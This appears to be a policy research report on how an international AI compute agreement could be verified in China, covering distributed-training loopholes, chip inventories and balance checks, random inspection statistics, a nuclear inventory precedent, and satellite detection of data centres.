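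Google also mixed two generations of its own chips in one training run and matched the quality of a fully synchronised run. This weakens the case for discounting mixed sites such as Sanjiangyuan, since loosely coordinated training would place lower demands on their chips. But Google's chips share software and a designer, so the test is only weak evidence about mixing chips from different makers.

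### China's Future Network Test Facility

China has a long-distance network that could in principle support training across cities. The Future Network Test Facility, a state research project that began in 2013, opened on 3 December 2025. It connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fibre and, unlike an ordinary internet connection, guarantees each task a certain bandwidth and delay. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, repeats a claim in Chinese media that the connected data centres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single one.

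Little public evidence supports that number. Introl cites news reports and no technical paper, and it doesn't give the number of chips or define efficiency. The most specific figures come from the project's director, Liu Yunjie, as reported by the *South China Morning Post*. Liu said that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters typically needs over 500,000 training steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the facility and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. A run would therefore last about 93 days with the facility and at least 208 without it.

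These figures compare the facility with a worse network, not with a single data centre as the 98% claim does. Checking that claim would require timing the same step on the same chips in one data centre. The step would take about 15.7 seconds there if 98% is right, but Introl reports no such measurement. It also names no frontier model trained on the facility, and Liu's figures could be extrapolated from a short test to a full run.

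The claim is still believable, because the loss in Epoch AI's sketch is no more than 5% on a network 4,800 km long, and the facility spans only about 2,000 km. A verifier should assume that data centres on the facility can train together, but should not rely on the 98% figure. Since the facility is public, the parties could agree that a declaration must name every data centre connected to it.

### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

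Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the simplest version of the objection. If a forbidden run needed 100,000 H100s, a state could split it across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. If this cost 30% more than using one site, the extra would be "well within the budget" of a state determined to cheat. They conclude that a verifier would have to monitor much smaller data centres.

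The 30% penalty is an assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Training in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, a single cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about 72 days. With a 30% penalty, the 20 sites would take 94 days. Epoch AI's trend implies a penalty nearer 80% for 20 sites, which would stretch the run to 130 days. A company racing its competitors might refuse to wait that long, but a government that wanted the model badly enough would accept the delay. The chips would amount to about a twentieth of China's estimated stock, and with *T* at 10,000 H100e, none of the sites would appear in a declaration.

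Nobody has shown that distributed training over slow links works at anything like frontier scale. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, and newer frontier models have probably widened the gap. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest internet-based runs has grown about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the internet-based runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because it doubts that such projects can gather enough chips.

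This is much less reassuring about a state. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) distinguish large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. A government breaking an agreement would be more like the companies, since it could already own the chips and could pay for better links. Covenant-72B was small largely because it had so few chips. Its full complement of 20 participants needed only about 160. A site with 5,000 H100s also has about 400 terabytes of fast memory, more than enough for a full copy of any published model, so it avoids the memory shortage that limits projects built on small machines. It is untested whether copies of a frontier-sized model would drift apart more than copies of a small one. Google's researchers expect the problem to be smaller for larger models, but their evidence covers only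 models up to 9 billion parameters.

The gap also depends on the agreement's cap. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is about 2,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A cap of 10^25 is about 20 times as much, and the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose is only twice as much. If the cap is low, a verifier has to assume that small sites can reach it together, because a group of volunteers has nearly done so.

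Scher and Thiergart's inference therefore holds for low caps and is a reasonable precaution for high ones. But lowering *T* to 1,000 would less than double the number of chips a violator needed, though it would force the violator to run many more sites, with more staff who might talk. On Epoch AI's trend, matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about a dozen sites of just under 10,000 H100e each, or 120,000 H100e in all. With *T* at 1,000, it would take about 200 sites and 200,000 H100e. China could supply either amount from its existing stock, so a verifier who wanted to rule out such a run would need some account of the total number of chips, whatever the value of *T*.

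*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a far more pessimistic view from Mueller, whom it treats as the strongest sceptic. Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. That would follow if any computer could contribute usefully to a frontier run, but the experiments that currently come closest to this use data-centre accelerators, not ordinary computers.

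### Counting sites together

Banks have long faced a similar problem with customers who split a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the equivalent for training runs "compute structuring". The usual remedy in finance is to add the payments together, and an agreement on compute could do the same:

> Each party shall add together all the clusters that one organisation owns, rents or controls. If the total is at least *T*, it shall report each of those clusters larger than 100 H100-equivalents, and the links between them.

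If one company held Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites, China would have to report all of them under this rule. The rule can't reveal sites that China leaves out, but if a foreign government discovered them, the omission would be a violation, which it wouldn't be under a plain threshold.

The difficulty in China is deciding what counts as one organisation. The state owns the big telecoms companies, runs the universities and commands the armed forces. If the whole state counts as one organisation, the rule covers nearly every government-owned cluster of any size and comes close to an inventory of state compute. If each company and ministry counts separately, officials could still direct several of them to work on one run. A customer may also rent chips from several cloud companies, and none of them would know the total, so they would have to report large customers to a common register.

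### Limiting the links

An agreement could also allow small sites but limit the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another while keeping their connection to the outside world very slow. This works in principle because training sends far more data than inference. A model's answer takes a few bytes per token, whereas one uncompressed gradient for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any of the operator's code, so the measure is less intrusive than most ways of checking what chips are doing.

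Better training methods have made such limits harder to set. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres and found that their method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. A limit set just below the conventional requirement would therefore have allowed more than 200 times the bandwidth their method needed. Participants in Covenant-72B managed with upload speeds that many offices have, so an effective limit would have to be below those speeds and might interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video.

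Reinforcement learning is a further problem because the sites that generate answers mostly send back text. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines spread across the internet to generate answers for training a 32-billion-parameter model. A tight limit on incoming data would slow this down because each machine has to receive updated copies of the model, but a limit on outgoing data alone would do little.

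In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models small clusters jointly exceeding proposed caps at sharply rising cost. The model extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. Rahman favours tracking chips over capping bandwidth. Bandwidth limits would require inspectors to know about each small site, visit it and keep checking its connections. The limits could therefore make small sites safer to permit, but only after China had declared them.

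## How a complete inventory of Chinese accelerators would be built

To build a complete inventory, the parties would first agree on which chips it covers. China would declare every such chip it held on a certain date, and the other side would compare the total with its own estimate, based on how many chips China had made, bought and lost. Owners would then register each chip's serial number and report transfers, inspectors would check a random sample of entries, and monitors at the factories would add new chips to the list. The estimate matters most because it can show that chips are missing from the list even when inspectors don't know where they are.

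### Which chips to count

The definition needs a minimum speed, and a small change in it can have a large effect. A minimum of 0.2 H100e would exclude Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and the average chip from most Chinese designers other than Huawei. Based on the chip counts and H100e totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (Aqib Zakaria, April 2026), that minimum would exclude about 2.5 million chips, over half of those in China. Together they provide 380,000 H100e, about a fifth of the country's compute. A minimum of 0.1 H100e would include all of these chips.

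Speed in one number format is also an incomplete measure. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei is redesigning its Ascend chips to do more calculations in low-precision formats, so a rule written around 8-bit operations could underrate them. A second threshold, for memory bandwidth, would help with chips like the H20, but the parties would have to review both thresholds as designs changed.

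The agreement would have to define a "chip" as one accelerator package. Each package holds one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and some memory, so switching between counting packages and counting dies could double or halve the inventory. The Ascend 910C, for example, has two logic dies. Nvidia announced one of its machines in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

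The inventory should also cover parts that a company could soon assemble into accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms built up about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in most AI chips, before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips. An inventory at that date that counted only finished accelerators would have missed this potential production.

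### The baseline and the balance

On the chosen date, every owner would report its chips to the Chinese government, which would pass the list to the other side or to an inspectorate. A verifier can test the total with a simple balance:

> expected stock = production + imports − exports − retirements

If the declared stock is well below the expected stock, either the declaration omits chips or the estimate is too high. The production and import figures come from ChinaTalk's count. The number of smuggled chips in the table is a rough conversion from H100 equivalents, since the newer smuggled models are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

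| Source of chips | Number of chips | Compute (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 1.97 million | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 0.3–0.5 million | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total in China | About 4.8 million | 1.8 million | – |

In the balance, this gives 904,000 + (460,000 + 452,000) − 0 − 0, or about 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk subtracts nothing for exports or burned-out chips, hence the two zeros. If 3% of chips failed each year, a stock of this size would lose 54,000 H100e annually, so an agreement would need evidence of each retirement. Owners could, for example, keep dead chips until an inspector had recorded their serial numbers.

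The total would be 1.15 million if all three categories were at the low end of their ranges, and 3 million if all were at the high end. Errors in different categories partly cancel out, so a more realistic range is about 1.4 to 2.7 million. Legal purchases are the best documented because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese production is harder to convert into H100e because outsiders have done little testing of whether Huawei's chips reach their rated speeds. The smuggling estimate comes from a simulation based on court cases and press reports, and news of one alleged plot raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

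Epoch AI's figures give a total of 1.78 million H100e, similar to ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and Epoch AI counts another 1.12 million as sold to China openly. The open sales cover only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), so Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure happens to offset the missing chips from other Chinese designers. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk took most of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

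If China declared 1.37 million H100e, the total would almost exactly match ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese production, but fall 450,000 short of the expected stock. China might have left out smuggled chips, or many of the chips counted as smuggled might never have reached China. The verifier would have good reason to ask questions but couldn't prove a violation from the shortfall alone.

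### Estimating the stock from its use

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimates China's total chip stock from the work the chips do. Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses in China keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, those uses need about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at a given moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. That implies a total of 2.8 million H100e. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million.

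ChinaTalk's supply-side count also comes to 2.8 million H100e, and the newsletter treats the match as a sign that both figures are roughly right. But the supply-side count includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies use in other countries, which leaves 1.8 million inside China.

The demand-side calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. Corvino's figures imply that about 271,000 H100e are working at an average moment, and if that is 20% of the stock, the stock is about 1.4 million. The method can rule out a total of 200,000 or 20 million, but it can't show whether a declaration is a few hundred thousand short.

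### China's official figures

The Chinese government publishes its own total for the country's AI computing capacity. 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, summarises the National Data Administration's report on 2025, which puts capacity at the end of that year at 1,590,000 PFLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and the report gives the figure in 16-bit operations (FP16). An H100 performs about one PFLOPS in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100e, whereas the same figure in 8-bit operations would equal only 800,000.

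The 1.6 million figure falls between ChinaTalk's totals, which are 1.37 million without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them. It is unclear whether officials counted smuggled chips or chips held by the military.

Older statistics are easy to misread. 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the National Data Administration's report for 2024, put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS (thousands of PFLOPS) in 32-bit operations. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the industry ministry's figure for the AI part of that total, 90 EFLOPS. Yet the market research firm IDC put Chinese AI computing power in 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS, as the journalist 谷 reported. AI chips are many times faster in 16-bit than in 32-bit, so a difference in format probably explains most of the eightfold gap. A reader who compared the official 90 EFLOPS for 2024 with the official 1,590 for 2025 would conclude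 that China's AI compute had grown almost eighteenfold in a year.

More recent figures are easier to compare. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) gives the total for mid-2025, and *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) gives the amount that a national platform could monitor that December. CGTN (2026) reports figures for March 2026. For June, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives the industry ministry's figures, and Internet Info Agency (2026) gives those of a state data institute. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) gives the National Data Administration's figures for July.

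| Date | Total (PFLOPS) | Total (H100e, if 16-bit) | Monitored nationally (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 780,000 | 0.79 million | – |
| End of 2025 | 1,590,000 | 1.61 million | 857,000 (54%) |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880,000 | 1.90 million | 1,370,000 (73%) |
| End of June 2026, ministry | 2,185,000 | 2.21 million | – |
| End of June 2026, data institute | 2,400,000 | 2.43 million | – |
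| End of July 2026 | 2,450,000 | 2.48 million | 1,450,000 (59%) |

The rise in the second half of 2025, about 820,000 H100e, is hard to explain by new chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in all of 2025, which is at most about 610,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling over the same twelve months is 312,000. Some of the rise may come from companies installing chips they had bought earlier, or from officials counting sites they had previously missed.

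The two figures, which Chinese state bodies gave for the same date in June 2026, differ by 215,000 PFLOPS, or about 217,000 H100e. That difference is more than two and a half times the size of Huawei's Horinger site. The government evidently has trouble counting the country's compute. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) lists unclear totals and delayed monitoring among the problems that a separate platform run under the industry ministry is meant to solve by connecting all 31 provinces. The National Data Administration's platform covered a smaller share of the total in July than in March, because capacity grew faster than coverage.

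A baseline declaration could therefore be wrong without any intent to deceive. The existing platforms would help Chinese officials find data centres, but the published figures measure capacity, while an inventory needs each chip's serial number and owner. Officials would probably have to collect that information directly from companies.

The national report is closer to a largest-cluster declaration. It gives a count of 42 clusters of about 10,000 chips or more at the end of 2025, without naming them. The average Chinese-made chip in ChinaTalk's count equals 0.37 H100e, so 10,000 of them amount to about 3,700 H100e. Many of the 42 clusters may fall below a threshold of 10,000 H100e, but China could presumably produce a list of these clusters much sooner than a list of all its chips.

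### How much compute a small error represents

An inventory that missed only 5% of nearly five million accelerators, spread over thousands of owners, would be a respectable result. But 5% of 1.8 million H100e is 90,000 H100e, which is more than Huawei has at Horinger and enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 81 days, in 8-bit at 40% utilisation.

The required accuracy depends on how many missing chips the parties want to rule out. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 H100e were missing, a verifier would need to know the stock to within about 0.5%. Current estimates are much less accurate than this. Even for legal foreign purchases, the best-documented category, ChinaTalk's range is 175,000 H100e wide. As the stock grows, the same percentage error also represents more chips. If Huawei makes the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects in 2026, China's total will be about 2.7 million by the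 end of the year, and a 5% error will be about 135,000 H100e.

Much of a missing 90,000 H100e might be old H20s in storerooms or chips that were transferred without paperwork, so the gap wouldn't necessarily mean there is a secret cluster.

A complete inventory would also account for more chips than a declaration of the largest clusters. The three known operating sites that clearly or probably exceed 10,000 H100e (Horinger, Alibaba's at Zhangbei and Meituan's) together hold about 130,000 H100e, or 7% of a national total of 1.8 million. Declaring the largest clusters would add others that outsiders don't know about, but could still leave most of China's chips unreported, perhaps more than a million H100e. An inventory with a 5% error would leave about 90,000 H100e unknown.

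### Serial numbers and random checks

Servers can usually read out the serial numbers of their own chips, so the baseline list would be quick to compile, but inspectors would be trusting the owner's machines. Looking at all 4.8 million chips, at two minutes each, would take about 80 person-years. If both buyer and seller had to report every transfer after the baseline, a sale that only one of them reported would show up as a mismatch.

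Random checks need far less work. If a share *f* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the chance that they miss every false one is:

> chance of finding nothing = (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of entries were false, inspectors would need to check 299 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of false entries but barely on the size of the inventory.

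| Share of entries that are false | Chips affected, out of 4.8 million | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 48,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4,800 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 480 | 29,956 |

This calculation holds only if inspectors choose the entries themselves, reach the chips before anyone can move them and always recognise a false entry. If they recognised only half of the false entries, they would need 598 checks when 1% of entries were false. Choosing entries at random would also send inspectors to hundreds of places. Checking many chips at a few sites would take less work, but such a sample could easily miss false entries, which are likely to be concentrated at particular sites.

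Innocent mistakes complicate the result. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 299 checks will turn up about three errors even in an honest inventory. Inspectors would need to know the normal error rate and look for a rate well above it, or for a pattern, such as one owner's fastest chips repeatedly missing.

More seriously, a sample drawn from the register can't reveal chips that are missing from it. To look for those, inspectors could find chips independently, through repair workshops, the second-hand market or insurance records, and check whether they are in the register. If 299 such chips were all registered, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the chips passing through those channels were unregistered. This check would miss chips that never pass through those channels, so a verifier would still have to estimate their number from production and imports.

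### Chips made in China

Foreign records are most useful for the older part of the stock. Nvidia knows how many H20s it sold to China. About half of the chips in ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million are foreign, although Nvidia's records may show only the first buyer of the smuggled ones. TSMC's records also help with Huawei's earlier products. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, and Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary.

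New chips increasingly come from inside China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's market shares for the first half of 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) adds that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier.

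IDC didn't say which Nvidia models it counted. The 678,000 chips would add about 100,000 H100e to China's stock if they were all H20s, but nearly 680,000 if they were all H200s. A chip count without models is therefore almost useless for estimating the balance. Similarly, ChinaTalk leaves out two of the smallest Chinese designers, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because they publish no specifications, though each has shipped at least 10,000 chips.

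To reconstruct Chinese production, a verifier would need records from the whole chain: SMIC, which makes most of the logic dies, the memory makers, the packaging companies, Huawei and about a dozen smaller designers. At present, memory limits output more than logic does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Devoting all of it to Ascend could yield tens of millions of dies a year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, because of the memory available:

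| Huawei chip | Output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Estimating the number of accelerators by tracking scarce HBM would have worked fairly well for the 910C, but it will work less well in 2026. Half of the chips expected that year use no HBM, and their memory is close to the low-power kind that phone makers buy in huge quantities. HBM will also become less scarce. CXMT's HBM production is expected to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which Epoch AI thinks would let Huawei make about a million H100e a year from Chinese HBM alone.

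Wafer records have a different weakness, because outsiders don't know how many dies on each wafer work. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 140 of them. 30,000 wafers would yield about 1.07 million accelerators if half the dies worked, and 1.29 million if 60% did. The difference is over 200,000 chips, or about 107,000 H100e, again more than Horinger. A verifier would do better to count finished accelerators at the final test, when they receive their serial numbers, and use wafer and memory records to check that count.

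China would have strong reasons to refuse such access. Yields, suppliers and production plans are trade secrets, and they are also what American officials would most like to know when designing export controls. Huawei would be revealing its weak points to the government trying to restrict its supply. An international inspectorate would reduce this problem if it reported only whether the totals matched, but its staff would still see the details.

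Tracking new chips would gradually make the uncertain baseline less important. At the rate the official figures have grown since the end of 2025, China's stock would double in about eleven months. After two years, less than a quarter of it would date from before the baseline, and a 5% error in the original count would be about 1% of the new total. But the missing 90,000 H100e would still exist, and better algorithms would have made them more useful.

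### South Africa's nuclear inventory

Nuclear inspectors have done a reconstruction like this. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material, and the agency had to judge whether the list was complete. President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly admit to the bombs until March 1993.

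The inspectors focused on the Valindaba enrichment plant, which had produced the weapons-grade uranium. They used its operating records to calculate how much it could have made and compared the result with the declaration. Initially, the accounts for uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, did not balance. After studying the records for longer, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. The case shows that inspectors can test whether a declaration is complete years after production, and that an honest declaration may look wrong at first.

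The South African task was much smaller. One plant had made all the weapons-grade uranium, and it had closed in 1990, so there was no new production to track. Chinese accelerators come from several factories that are still expanding and from imports, some of which left no reliable record. South Africa also wanted to convince the world that it had given up its weapons, and it opened sites and files that it was not obliged to show, whereas China would be protecting an industry it intends to keep.

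The inspectors in South Africa could also check the records against the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, because its amount can be calculated from the quantity and purity of the enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot similarly calculate how many accelerators a chip factory makes from the silicon it uses, because the yield depends on how well the factory is run.

Accelerators are easier to account for than uranium, partly because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, with some error each time. Accelerators also go out of date. Weapons-grade uranium missing from a 1991 inventory would still work in a bomb today, but chips missed in a 2026 count will wear out, and in a few years newer ones will do the same work with far less electricity.

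## Finding clusters that were not declared

A verifier cannot tell from a declaration alone whether it is complete. Comparing China's declared total with estimates of production and imports might show that chips are missing, but not where they are. To find an undeclared cluster, a verifier would need satellite images, power or supplier records, intelligence, or a tip. All of these work better on large sites.

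### What satellite images show

AI data centres produce so much heat that most have large cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. They also need rows of backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these three features together to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory, though Chinese substations are often indoors.

Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about a site that outsiders already know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Aerial photographs can also be used this way. In Memphis, they showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, while xAI's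 permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A verifier could check the entries in a Chinese declaration in the same way.

Images are much less useful for finding a site that nobody has mentioned. The Federation of American Scientists considers them poorly suited to this, and its study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then uses images to find the exact location. For example, it found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that they were somewhere in the county.

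Picking out data centres from all the other buildings in China is harder than paying for satellite images. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering the whole country would cost at least $144 million, and the United States also has its own satellites.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows how researchers get from a picture of a roof to a number of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have so few cooling towers that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips, so the estimate leaves them out. For the others, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units and applied this formula:

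> power for computers = cooling capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Epoch AI then multiplied that figure by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district. This gives about 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 for the three that were operating by August 2026.

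Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips used that power. They took Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assumed that chips went into service four months after sale, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Based on Huawei's published specifications, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the total is roughly 81,000 H100e.

The dates when buildings began operating also come mostly from images. Epoch AI looked for a finished exterior and for coloured streaks around the cooling fans, which appear when the fans are turning.

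| Building | Date judged operating | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (west) | 11 June 2025 | Finished exterior, fans turning | 19,000 H100e, 42 MW |
| 4 (south) | 12 May 2026 | Finished exterior, fans turning, cars parked outside | 41,000 H100e, 87 MW |
| 5 (south) | 18 August 2026 | Finished exterior, fans turning | 81,000 H100e, 170 MW |
| 2 (west) | 22 December 2026 (projected) | Local government notice of completion in September, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 H100e, 216 MW |
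| 6 (south) | 17 February 2028 (projected) | Construction times of similar buildings | 141,000 H100e, 351 MW |

The first three dates are those of the images, so the buildings may have started operating earlier. On 5 March 2026, Building 4 still had a crane over it and did not seem to be fully operating. By the next dated observation, on 12 May, it was fully operating. If it had started on 6 March and trained a model in 16-bit at 30% utilisation, its 22,000 H100e could have done about 4 × 10^25 FLOP by 12 May, four times the 10^25 cap in some proposals. More frequent images would shorten the gap between observations.

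The amount of compute is less certain than the dates. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Part of the uncertainty comes from the cooling formula. Epoch AI's tests suggest that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

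Unfamiliar Chinese designs could cause similar mistakes. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab, planned for up to 800 megawatts, whose cooling system has no central chillers. The 76% occupancy figure for Horinger is a district average, so it may not hold for Huawei's buildings. Most importantly, Epoch AI inferred the chip models from sales.

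A verifier with only this estimate could not dispute any declaration between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e at Horinger. If the reporting threshold were 100,000 H100e, the verifier could not tell from the images whether China had to declare the site. The images would be enough for a threshold of 10,000, because even the low end of the range is well above it.

Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.112 million H100e, or 5.5% using Epoch AI's higher figure of 1.475 million. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a larger campus, elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts, so China would have at least one site to declare even at a threshold of 100,000. Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and thought that only this campus and a Huawei site at Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner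 of TikTok, as the possible owner of the Ulanqab chips, but labels this speculative. A declaration would have to name the operator, which can't be identified from an image.

Huawei did not hide Horinger. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion of Building 2. The case is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site, but only weak evidence that they could find a secret one.

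### Detection by size of site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how the chance of finding a site falls with its size. They assume about one kilowatt for each H100e.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Visible difference from ordinary buildings | If the state isn't hiding it | If the state is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders can't rule it out |
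| 10,000 | 10 MW | Far more cooling than other buildings of its size | Mostly detectable | Outsiders can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar equipment | Hard to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None | Not detectable from outside | Not detectable from outside |

The sharp fall below 10,000 H100e is due to cooling equipment. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100e could fit into about 2,000 square metres, so its cooling towers would look out of place. At a tenth of that capacity, the site would use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a supermarket or an office block.

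The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one open-source project, a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Clymer apparently tested nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The four misses are also weak evidence that smaller sites can't be found, because a method that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

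A verifier also has a harder task than a classifier, which only judges the images it is given. The verifier has to search a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of wrongly flagged buildings to check.

The limit in H100e is probably lower for Chinese chips than the table implies. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume, so a site with similar chips would reach 10 megawatts at about 4,800 H100e. Sites with smuggled Nvidia chips would be harder to find because those chips do more computation for the same power.

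Even a small chance of finding each site matters if a violation needs many of them. Splitting a run the size of Grok 4's among sites of just under 1,000 H100e would take about 200 sites. If outsiders had a 1% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding at least one would be:

> 1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

For twelve sites of just under 10,000 H100e, the same 1% chance of finding each site would give only an 11% chance of finding at least one, though each of those sites would be easier to find. Both results assume that the discoveries are independent. A state that hid one site well would probably hide the others well too, so the true chances are lower.

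Under a complete inventory, inspectors who found even one such site unregistered would have grounds to look for more. A plain largest-cluster declaration with a threshold of 1,000 would make all 200 sites legal.

### Power and supplier records

A data centre uses electricity at a fairly steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think a load of 10 megawatts would be noticeable in a utility's records, but would not by itself identify an AI data centre. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States. A load of one megawatt could also come from a cold-storage warehouse, a hotel or a supermarket.

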